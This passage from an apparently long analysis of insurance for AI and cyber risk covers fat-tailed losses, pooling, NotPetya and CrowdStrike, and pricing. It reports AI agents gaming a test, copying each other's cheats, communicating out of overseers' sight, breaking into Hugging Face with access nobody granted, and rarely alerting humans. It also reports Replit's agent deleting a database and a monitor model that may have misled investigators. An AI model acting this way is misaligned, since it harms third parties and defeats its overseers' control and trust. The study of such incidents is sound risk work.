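| Advisen, negligent | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
| SAS, malicious | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| SAS, negligent | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |

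Eling and colleagues conclude that the mean is infinite in most cases, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests because three of the four ranges for the exponent include 1. Advisen lists more than 111,000 incidents but gives a cost for only 5,789, and only 87 of the malicious ones were above the threshold. With the same method and an estimate of 0.90, ruling out an exponent of 1 would take about 620 such losses.

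Other studies disagree on whether cyber losses have a finite mean. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds that losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly had infinite means, regardless of business sector. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) uses complaints to the French gendarmerie and estimates a tail exponent of 1.24, which implies a finite mean but infinite variance. It concludes that the risk is insurable.

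Differences in data sources may explain part of the disagreement. Commercial databases rely heavily on public reports, which are more likely to cover large losses, while police complaints also include small ones. Eling and colleagues looked for this bias by comparing incidents from just before and just after US states began requiring companies to disclose breaches. They found no clear change in the losses, though the test covered only incidents involving personal data. Their method also gave exponents of 1.05 and 1.11 for non-cyber operational losses, so tails this fat are not unique to cyber risk.

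More data did help researchers estimate how often incidents occur. Eling and colleagues found that the number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades, while the distribution of their costs had not clearly worsened. They had to correct for late reports, because the raw counts showed a false decline in recent years. In Advisen's data, an average of 182 days passed before anyone noticed an incident, and another 836 before it entered the database.

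### Why pooling can fail

Suppose an insurer wants enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Each policy produces one loss a year of at least $1,000, the losses are independent, and they follow a power law with exponent α. The capital it needs follows in three steps:

1. When the tail is this fat, a huge total almost always comes from one huge loss. The chance that n losses add up to more than x thousand dollars is therefore about n times the chance that a single loss does, or n · x^(−α).
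2. Setting this equal to 1/200 gives x = (200n)^(1/α).
3. Capital therefore grows as n^(1/α), which is faster than the number of policies if α is below 1.

Whether a bigger insurer is safer depends on the exponent, and estimates of it differ. At 0.8, one policy needs about $750,000 of capital, and 100 policies need 316 times as much, about $240 million, or $2.4 million each. At 0.65, each of the 100 policies needs about 12 times as much capital as one policy alone. At 1.24, the figure from the French complaints, pooling 100 policies roughly halves the capital each one needs.

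The losses in this example are independent, so correlation does not explain the extra capital. If all 100 policies always had the same loss as one another, they would need only 100 times the capital of one. Independent policies need more because they give the insurer 100 separate chances of a ruinous loss.

The problem extends beyond the worst years. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that sharing independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean makes every level of loss more likely to be exceeded. Suppose two companies each face such a loss, with a minimum of $1 million and an exponent of 1. Alone, each has a 20% chance of losing more than $5 million. If they split their losses equally, each has a 24% chance of paying more than $5 million, because it pays half of the other's loss as well as half of its own.

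This cannot happen when the mean loss is finite. Sharing leaves each company's mean loss unchanged, but the mean would rise if losses above every level became more likely.

### What a policy limit leaves out

Insurers cap what they pay, so the average insured loss is always finite. With an exponent of 0.8 and a minimum loss of $1,000, a policy with a $1 million limit has an expected cost of about $15,900. A $1 billion limit raises that to about $75,200.

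Pooling works if losses have a finite mean, but the pool may have to be enormous. The table shows the capital needed for policies with a $1 billion limit.

| Number of policies | Capital per policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | $750,000 |
| 100 | $2.4 million |
| 1.9 million | $85,000 |

The limit makes no difference to the pool of 100, because the worst year in 200 costs far less than $1 billion. *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (Ibragimov and Walden, 2007) argues that in cases like this, a model with unlimited losses can be a reasonable approximation for a small number of capped risks. With a $1 million limit, about 10,000 policies are enough to make the average cost as predictable as it is for the pool of 1.9 million.

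An insurer that starts small may therefore be worse off than one that stays out. In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden call this a "nondiversification trap", in which insurers may refuse to cover a risk that the market as a whole has the capacity to share. They suggest that a central agency could help by coordinating insurers.

Insurers can avoid the trap by setting low limits, which leave the customer to bear any loss above the limit. In the example, only one loss in 250 exceeds $1 million. But if the largest possible loss is $10 billion, a policy with a $1 million limit pays 13% of the expected cost. Eling and colleagues report that cyber insurers mostly offered less than $1 million of cover, and cite an estimate that over 90% of cyber losses are not covered by insurance. Low limits are only part of the reason, because many companies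 buy no cyber insurance.

### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

A limit on each policy does not restrict how many customers claim at once, so ten thousand policies with $1 million limits can cost $10 billion in a single day.

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through a compromised update to Ukrainian accounting software and disabled computers around the world, including those of the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, and insurers' share was roughly $3 billion. Most of the insured loss fell on property and other policies that did not mention cyber attacks. Insurers call this silent cover.

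After NotPetya, the main changes were to contracts. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance, and its insurers cited the policies' exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the exclusion did not apply. By then the Lloyd's of London insurance market had begun requiring policies to state whether they covered cyber losses. From March 2023 it also required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. NotPetya also exposed a weakness in models that rely on counts of stolen records, because its victims mainly lost the use of their computers.

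The next big test came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures companies against outages, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, and that cyber insurance would cover 10–20% of it. Large companies bore much of the loss themselves before their cover began, and many policies paid for interrupted business only after a wait of several hours. The outage changed contracts less than NotPetya did, but it gave insurers a reason to check whether their policies covered a supplier's mistakes as well as attacks. It also gave modellers a real example of an accident at a shared supplier.

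Even the total for the CrowdStrike outage is uncertain. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.7 billion, less than a third of Parametrix's figure.

Because very large events are rare, Henderson and colleagues studied smaller events that also had several victims. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events behind over 5,000 claims. The number of victims followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.74, so an event with ten times as many victims is about 5.5 times rarer. The largest was the data theft through MOVEit, a file-transfer program.

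Henderson and colleagues then assumed that losses rise in proportion to the number of victims, and that an event the size of MOVEit costs $2 billion. They therefore expect an event costing at least $200 billion once every 206 years on average. They argue that such a loss is bearable, since two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more.

The 206-year figure is very uncertain. It is an average over 10,000 resampled versions of the data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. A few versions with extremely long gaps raise the average. If the gaps follow a lognormal curve, half of them are shorter than about 65 years. The number of victims is also only a rough guide to dollar losses. An attack on CDK Global, a software supplier to car dealers, was among the four costliest events but ranked seventh by number of victims.

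The estimate may also be too pessimistic. A lognormal curve, which makes the largest events rarer, fitted the data at least as well as the power law. People also react during an attack. As news of NotPetya spread, companies not yet infected switched off their computers.

### How far AI resembles cyber risk

In both AI and cyber risk, many customers depend on the same suppliers. A faulty update from one of the three companies that supply most AI models could affect many customers on the same day, as CrowdStrike's did. Both risks also change quickly. If the exponent for hacks did fall by almost half in about a decade, insurers relying on old records can misjudge the shape of the tail as well as the number of losses. Trout and colleagues add that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is now silent cover in existing policies, as most of the insured loss from NotPetya was.

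The analogy between cyber and AI losses is weaker when nothing visibly breaks. A cyber claim usually starts with an attack or an outage, so there is an event to date, report and describe in a contract. An AI system can cause a loss while working as designed, with no attacker involved. Suppose a company tells an AI purchasing agent to find the cheapest supplier, and the agent picks one that soon goes bankrupt. The agent followed its instructions, and its logs show no fault. The company and its insurer could disagree about whether the AI caused the loss or the company made a bad purchase.

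Losses from AI agents' decisions are also harder to count than losses from data breaches. All 50 US states require companies to report data breaches, and those reports supply much of the public record. A company that loses money through an agent's poor purchases has no similar duty. The number of records an organisation holds also limits the size of a breach, whereas the possible cost of an agent's decisions depends on what its owner lets it do, which can change quickly.

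The cyber record is therefore most relevant to AI losses that begin with an attack or a failed update. Even for those, an insurer would be unwise to use an exponent estimated from cyber data, since published estimates range from about 0.3 for hacked records to 1.24 for the French complaints.

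## The July 2026 agent break-in: copies of a model failing together

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had launched the agents to test their hacking skills and meant each one to work alone. Unlike most car crashes, the agents' failures were far from independent. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, and most joined within a day of one another.

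### What the agents did

The test, called ExploitGym, asks each agent to attack a target program using a particular security flaw. This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the targets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

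OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. On 11 July one agent showed that Hugging Face was vulnerable, and the share of the message board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

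OpenAI (2026) first described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Information about the scoring was a reason for 97 of them and the main reason for about 60, while finding solutions or other agents' records was the main reason for about 30. An AI model classified these reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications carefully.

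The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they wrongly concluded that the scoring system would search their records for signs of cheating, and hundreds of them acted on that same belief. OpenAI used no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

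Agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part, and they found none that tried to alert a human.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other services. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its side. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

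### One incident or 700

An incident database could reasonably record this as one break-in or as 700 agents misbehaving. The choice greatly changes any estimate of how often such failures happen.

Suppose OpenAI launched 30,000 agents. If the 700 that misbehaved had acted independently, the rate of misbehaviour would be 2.3%, with a 95% range of about 2.2% to 2.5%, which is precise enough to set a price. But the agents were reacting to the same discovery and to one another, so that range is far too narrow. If the break-in is counted as a single event, the expected number of such events over the same amount of testing could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.025 to 5.6, so the highest plausible rate is about 220 times the lowest.

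For most purposes, it is better to count the break-in as one event. Insurers would treat the Great Heck rail crash, which killed or seriously injured 92 people, as one accident, because the number of people hurt affects its severity, not its frequency. The case for counting one event is even stronger here because the agents caused a single loss together. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached alone. If so, seven hundred agents working separately might not have caused a break-in.

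The figure of 700 is useful for a different question, how likely an agent is to join an attack already under way. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined. The denominator for that rate should be the number of agents that saw the messages, not the number that OpenAI launched.

For the break-in, the natural unit of exposure is a large test in which many agents can reach a shared system. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many such tests take place. The number of agents in each test also matters, because a larger group has more chances to make the first discovery and more agents to act on it.

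An analyst could count the break-in and the activity around it as one long incident or as several. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, and agents in an earlier run of ExploitGym had taken control of an internal system in late June. Activity against OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. These are possible near misses, but few resemble the break-in in scale.

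### The arithmetic of a common shock

Suppose 10,000 users each have a 1% chance of suffering an AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, an insurer should expect 100 a year, give or take about 10. Now suppose all 10,000 users depend on one model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for all of them at once. The expected number is still 100 a year, but 99 years in 100 have no failures and the remaining one has 10,000.

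For n users who each fail with probability p, the variance of the number of failures is

n · p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two users' failures. With independent failures, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is 10. When everyone fails together, ρ is 1 and it is 995. The correlation does not have to be anywhere near 1 to matter. At 0.01, which would be hard to detect by comparing pairs of users, the standard deviation is already 100, as large as the mean.

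| How the 10,000 users fail | Average per year | Standard deviation | Largest likely shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 100 | 10 | None |
| In four equal groups, each with its own provider | 100 | 497 | 2,500 failures, about one year in 25 |
| Mostly independently, with a rare failure of everyone | 100 | 313 | 10,000 failures, one year in 1,000 |
| All together | 100 | 995 | 10,000 failures, one year in 100 |

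The third row may be the most dangerous in practice. In an ordinary year, each user independently has a 0.9% chance of failing, but once in 1,000 years everyone fails. An insurer with ten years of records would almost certainly have seen about 90 failures a year, give or take nine or ten, and those records would pass any ordinary test of independence. The insurer would underestimate the average cost by only 10%, but its records would not include a year in which everyone fails, and such a year would bankrupt it.

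Adding users does not make failures more predictable if the same shock hits them all. With independent failures, going from 10,000 users to a million reduces the standard deviation from 10% of the mean to 1%. When everyone fails together, it stays at about ten times the mean, however many users there are. Only more years of data help, and by the rule of three it takes about 300 years without a shock to show that the yearly chance of one is below 1%.

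None of these examples involves a power law. Each user can lose only a fixed amount, and the total cannot exceed 10,000 failures, so the tail is not fat in the strict sense. The total could have a fat tail if shocks varied enough in size. The study by Henderson and colleagues suggests this is possible, since the number of victims per event in cyber insurance claims roughly followed a power law.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

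Agents can fail together because they share a flaw or because one agent's failure leads to another's. The break-in seems to have involved both, and they are hard to separate using its records. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied the spread of failures directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions prohibited special tricks to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned that test's expected answer.

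Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents in those teams produced the cheats themselves, so some teams may have had problems that were easier to cheat on. A later experiment avoided this by controlling what the record contained. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the same model, from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model. Seeing an accepted cheat therefore does make agents cheat more, but the size of the increase varies a lot between models.

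Tests of lone agents can greatly understate how often agents cheat in a team. If each agent has an independent 7% chance of starting to cheat on its own, the chance that at least one does so is 25% in a team of four, 69% in a team of 16 and 99% in a team of 64. If an automatic check then accepts that cheat and the other agents can see it, nearly the whole team may copy it. A 7% failure rate in testing could rise above 90% in use without any change to the model.

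Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were always honest. None of the work was marked as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds.

The planted cheater cannot explain most of that first 11%, which is about 21 agents per network, because only six agents in each network could see its work. Another experiment suggests that some of the clustering came from a shared obstacle rather than from copying. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheater. A network can apparently be very vulnerable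 on one task and immune on the next, so an average rate of spread is hard to use in a forecast.

The experiments measured cheating on programming problems, not losses, but they make the rapid growth of the Hugging Face attack less surprising. They also show that it did not require an unusual model, since every agent in Vaid's study ran on a model that had already been released.

### Shared errors and shared providers

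Using different models should reduce the risk of failing together, and in Vaid's experiments it sometimes did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A mixture of models may protect a company even if nobody can predict which one will resist copying cheats.

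Models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, they found that two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so random mistakes would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

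This seems to conflict with Li's finding that successive versions of GPT-5 rarely gave the same wrong answer about obscure facts. But two models can both get a person's birthplace wrong and still give different answers, because there are thousands of possible wrong answers. An insurer cares more about whether the models fail on the same question, since two different invented birthplaces can lead to two claims just as easily as the same one given twice.

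Three providers are behind more than 80% of deployments, so most customers do not have much variety. If the three have equal shares, a failure at one would affect about 2,700 of every 10,000 deployments. That is a rough upper estimate for many faults, because each provider offers several models and a fault in one version need not affect the others, though an outage of the whole service could affect them all. The figure counts deployments, not the money that depends on them, so it could overstate or understate the possible loss.

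*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* contrasts such a failure with a hurricane, which has an outside cause and a measurable strength. An update that makes a model invent facts about one subject has neither. Insurers can map the houses on a coast and estimate the damage at each wind speed, but they have no similar scale for model faults. A customer also may not know which tasks a fault affects.

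The paper suggests a second provider as a partial remedy, provided the backup works. If each provider is down 1% of the time and the outages are independent, both will be down only 0.01% of the time. If the second is down a fifth of the time that the first is, both will be down 0.2% of the time, which is 20 times as often but still a fifth of the risk with one provider. A backup helps much less when a model gives plausible wrong answers, because the customer has to notice the problem before switching.

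### How losses could become extreme

A common shock can multiply an ordinary loss by the number of customers. The evidence for this route to an extreme AI loss is stronger than for any other, although the largest examples, such as the CrowdStrike outage, come from conventional software. Robotaxi fleets have shown the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

A cascade works differently, because each failure causes others. Suppose each failure leads to R more on average. When R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is 1/(1 − R). This is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. When R is exactly 1, in the standard model of cascades, the chance of more than s failures falls roughly as 1/√s. That is a power law with a tail index of 2, so the mean is infinite. When R is above 1, a cascade has some chance of reaching almost everyone.

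Cascades can therefore create a fat tail even if every failure does the same amount of harm. Vaid's experiments provide data on spread but not a value of R for agents at work, and the second problem suggests that R may vary greatly between tasks. A small error in R also matters more as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the expected size of a cascade.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes a third route. Some quantity, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks, varies at random. Below a critical value the AI system is safe, and above it the system jumps to a harmful state. The further details determine whether this produces a fat tail, and Perrier allows two versions:

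- **Harm grows with the distance past the threshold.** In Perrier's main example, the system's state changes with the square root of that distance. If the loss is the square of the state, the loss is simply proportional to the distance. Its tail is then fat only if the quantity that crossed the threshold already had a fat tail.
- **Harm is greatest just past the threshold.** If the state instead varies as one over the square root of the distance, and the loss is again its square, halving the distance doubles the loss. The chance of landing within a tiny distance of the threshold is proportional to that distance, so the loss has a tail index of 1. This version does create a fat tail from ordinary randomness, but it implies that barely crossing the line is worse than crossing it by a long way.

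The second version is hard to picture for an AI system. Perrier describes the model as a toy, does not specify what the critical quantity measures, and does not fit the model to data. A threshold can make losses sudden, as when one discovery drew hundreds of agents into the attack on Hugging Face, but sudden losses can still have a modest maximum.

Losses may also grow because people give agents more permissions, though the evidence so far is limited to individual cases, such as Replit's agent deleting a database. If the possible loss is the value of whatever an agent can reach, the tail of losses will partly reflect how that value is spread across companies, a few of which are vastly larger than the rest. Wider permissions would raise the tail index only if the largest possible losses grew faster than the typical ones.

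The permissions a company grants its agents don't reliably limit the losses they can cause either. OpenAI's agents ended up with access that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given them. An insurer who used the agents' initial access to estimate the largest loss they could cause would have put it close to zero.

### Fixing every copy at once

Shared models also have an advantage, because a developer can correct every copy at once, while a company that finds a dangerous habit in one employee cannot quickly remove it from all the others. OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users within about a week. After the break-in, the company deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

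Fixing a fault quickly limits the total harm when the harm builds up gradually. If a fault harms 0.1% of 10,000 users each day, it will harm about 70 in a week but more than 3,000 in a year. A fast fix helps much less when most of the damage happens in the first hours. The attack on Hugging Face went from a first working method to control of parts of the company's systems in under a day.

The fix also has to address the cause. After agents took control of an internal system in late June, OpenAI paused some tests, closed the weakness the agents had used and erased their messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI had removed one route, but the agents still had impossible tasks and still tended to look for ways around them.

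Monitoring can stop a failure from spreading if it works early enough. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheater's work. With one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, two did. In the large networks, warnings kept the share of cheaters at 12% instead of 30%. But in another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had not.

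Agents sometimes copied cheats they could still see, even after a reviewer had rejected them. Vaid had an AI reviewer check submissions, and it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats copied them. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

The reviewer in that experiment ran on the same model as the agents it checked, so a monitor does not always share the faults of what it monitors. Wijk and colleagues were less confident about their own investigation. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

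OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the break-in, but it had turned them off to measure the models' full abilities. This suggests that an ordinary customer's agents are less likely to do the same. It is weaker evidence that staff would stop the agents after an alarm. An alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to the agents' improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

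The attack had mostly faded before anyone intervened to stop it. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably shut them down. The next day, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

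## Insurance for AI: setting prices and limits without a claims history

Most insurance cover for AI agents today is unintentional. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent cover, from policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. An agent's owner may claim on a professional liability policy if the agent gives a client bad advice, or on a cyber policy if it leaks customer records. The insurer has charged nothing extra for either risk and often doesn't know which policyholders use agents.

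Insurers may also underestimate the risk. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five in a Deloitte survey reported mature controls for autonomous agents.

### Exclusions and new policies

In January 2026, standard exclusions for generative AI took effect in many US states. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for American insurers, filed them as optional additions to commercial general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to outsiders. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. By mid-2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms. Insurers can choose whether to use an approved form, so that figure doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

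The standard wording defines generative AI as any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code. This treats a tool that drafts slogans the same as an agent that moves money. The exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, so an insurer and a policyholder could dispute whether it applies when an employee edits a chatbot's draft and the final version libels someone.

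A smaller group of insurers sells policies that name AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares their public materials and finds that they emphasise different risks.

| Insurer | Main emphasis |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Models that perform worse than promised or deteriorate over time |
| Armilla and parts of Lloyd's | Invented facts and AI liability more broadly |
| Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC | Intellectual property and technology companies' errors |
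| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems |
| Coalition | Deepfakes and cyber attacks that use AI |

Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on stand-alone AI policies at $50 million and say the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much. Other insurers add AI cover to an existing policy, often with a sub-limit (a lower cap on one kind of loss).

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* sorts 55 AI threats into those that insurers cover explicitly, cover silently, exclude, or cannot cover in the usual way. The last group contains three different problems. The first is an agent that can read private data, receive untrusted content and send messages outside the company, which is so easy to exploit that its owner should fix it before seeking insurance. The second is lying to investors about AI, which is deliberate, and insurers have long refused to cover deliberate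 acts. The third is that many customers depend on the same few models, and it is the only new problem of the three. The paper counts a risk as covered if an insurer's marketing mentions it, so it probably overstates what insurers would pay.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by faults in the underlying model. A customer could then buy AI insurance and still have no cover for the failure most likely to affect thousands of companies at once. The exclusion would also be hard to enforce, because an investigator would have to find out whether the model or the customer's own software was at fault. That might require rerunning the prompts on the bare model and checking the instructions, the added training data and every document the agent retrieved, which is often impossible without detailed logs.

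In a 2025 report by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, over 90% of business leaders said they needed insurance designed for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. One condition of insurability is a price that both sides can accept, and whether an extra 10% is enough for insurers depends on how often the worst losses occur.

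### Capping the loss by contract

The reinsurer Gen Re argues that nobody can estimate how often the largest AI and cyber events will occur. It compares two jars of 20 marbles, one known to contain a single amber marble and one whose colours nobody can see. A bet on drawing amber has a fair price only for the first jar. A computer model will still produce a price for the second, but only because someone has assumed what the jar contains.

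Gen Re's alternative is to limit the possible loss in the policy wording. In its example, an insurer has 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $15,000 premium and a $2 million limit, for a total premium of $150 million. About 200 customers a year have an ordinary incident, which costs $250,000 on average, or $50 million in all. The insurer can price these incidents from its own claims record.

Now suppose 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker corrupts its model so that it recommends code containing a backdoor. If the attacker breaks into all 4,000 through it at once, the insurer could owe 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion. A sub-limit of $100,000 per policy for losses from a shared software source reduces this to $400 million.

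| | Full limit of $2 million | Sub-limit of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most the insurer pays if the assistant fails | $8 billion | $400 million |
| Multiple of yearly premium | 53 | 2.7 |
| Most it pays if all 10,000 customers are affected | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Frequency at which the insurer breaks even | Once in 80 years | Once in 4 years |

The last row is an addition to Gen Re's example. It assumes that every affected customer claims the maximum, and it uses the $100 million of premium left after ordinary claims, before expenses. The result suggests that Gen Re slightly overstates its case, because an insurer can calculate the cap without a probability but still needs one to decide whether the premium is adequate. With the sub-limit, a rough estimate is enough. An insurer may have no idea whether such an attack happens once in 50 years or once in 500, but with the sub-limit it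 makes money either way. With full limits, it would lose money if the attack happened once in 50 years and make money if it happened once in 500.

The 10% extra that many business leaders would pay comes to $15 million a year here. That would pay for one $400 million event every 27 years or one $8 billion event every 533 years.

Reinsurers also cap their losses. Under a quota share, a reinsurer takes a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and losses, but many cyber contracts limit its payments to about 300% of the premium it received. If Gen Re's imaginary insurer passed on half its business, the reinsurer would receive $75 million and pay at most $225 million. With the sub-limit, total losses including ordinary claims would be $450 million, and the reinsurer's half would equal its cap. With full limits, the insurer would have to pay about $7.8 billion itself.

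If the attack cost each of the 4,000 customers $1 million, the insurer would pay $400 million under the sub-limit, and the customers would bear the other $3.6 billion. A company that relies heavily on the assistant might reasonably consider this very little insurance.

The cap also depends on the policy's wording. The $400 million figure assumes that the insurer knows which customers use the assistant, though the $1 billion figure holds even if it doesn't. Both are limits for one event, so two events in a year could cost twice as much. The industry's model wording identifies a widespread event by the number of outside computer systems affected, with five as the suggested minimum. That test suits malware better than bad advice from an AI model, which may leave every computer working normally. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attack on the Twin Towers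 counted as one event or two. An AI policy would likewise have to specify, for example, whether similar false answers that come from one bad data set are a single loss.

### Prices from tests and usage

Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about pricing ordinary failures. They would replace the missing claims record with tests of the customer's own system, and they propose

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

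The first three terms give the expected loss, with probability measured per use. The next three adjust for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many customers claiming at once.

Suppose an agent handles a million refund requests a year, tests suggest it makes a wrong payment once in 10,000 requests, and each mistake costs $200. The expected loss is $20,000. With adjustments of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.3 and a profit margin of 10%, the premium is $52,000.

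The probability of failure is the easiest term to estimate more precisely. One failure in 10,000 test requests is compatible with an expected yearly loss from about $500 to $111,000. But a computer can run a million simulated requests, and 100 failures in a million would narrow the range to about plus or minus 20%. Motor insurers can't rerun a year's traffic to collect more data in this way. Tests also measure the current version of the system, whereas claims come from older versions. The weakness of simulated tests is that real customers may behave differently from simulated ones.

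To estimate severity, Trout and colleagues would start with the cost of similar human mistakes, such as a data breach or a libel. They would then estimate the upper end of the range by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail as badly as possible. Red teaming can show that an agent is able to empty a bank account, but it is less convincing as proof of a maximum loss, because testers find only the failures they think to look for. Treating the worst test result as the worst possible loss is another form of Taleb's Lucretius fallacy.

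The accumulation loading is a multiplier, so it makes the charge for a common shock proportional to the customer's ordinary losses, but the two need not be related. If the refund agent's policy has a $2 million limit and a shock would use all of it, a 1% yearly chance of the shock adds $20,000 to the expected loss, doubling it, while a 0.1% chance adds $2,000. The test of the refund agent provides no evidence about which probability is right. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the accumulation loading is the most uncertain term.

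One argument that careful selection and monitoring reduce claims comes from cyber insurance, where the best quarter of insurers consistently have much lower claims relative to premiums than the market. Some of that gap is inevitable, since ranking insurers by their results will always put lucky ones near the top. Better evidence would be the same insurers staying in the top quarter year after year.

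The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, maintains a certification standard for AI agents that requires tests every quarter, an interest the paper discloses.

### Borrowed distributions

An insurer could also start with losses from a similar technology and adjust them. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, takes a known distribution F, such as delays caused by conventional warehouse machines, and adds a small chance ε of an extreme failure:

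F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) · F(t) + ε · F_Z(t)

F_AI(t) is the chance that the AI system's loss is no more than t. F_Z is a fat-tailed distribution for the extreme failures, such as the generalized Pareto. The formula is a standard way to combine ordinary and extreme losses, but ε and the tail index ξ are hard to choose. Perrier suggests setting both by expert judgement and revising them as data arrive.

The table shows how much its figures depend on ξ, using values of ξ from risks with a longer record. The figures assume a 2% chance of an extreme failure each year and a scale σ of $1 million.

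| Source of the borrowed index | ξ | Expected cost per year | Loss exceeded one year in 1,000 | Loss exceeded one year in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secura's large car claims | 0.29 | $28,000 | $4.8 million | $28 million |
| European motor liability, highest estimate | 0.65 | $57,000 | $9.2 million | $210 million |
| French cyber complaints | 0.81 | $103,000 | $13 million | $570 million |
| Malicious cyber losses in Advisen | 1.11 | Infinite | $24 million | $4.2 billion |

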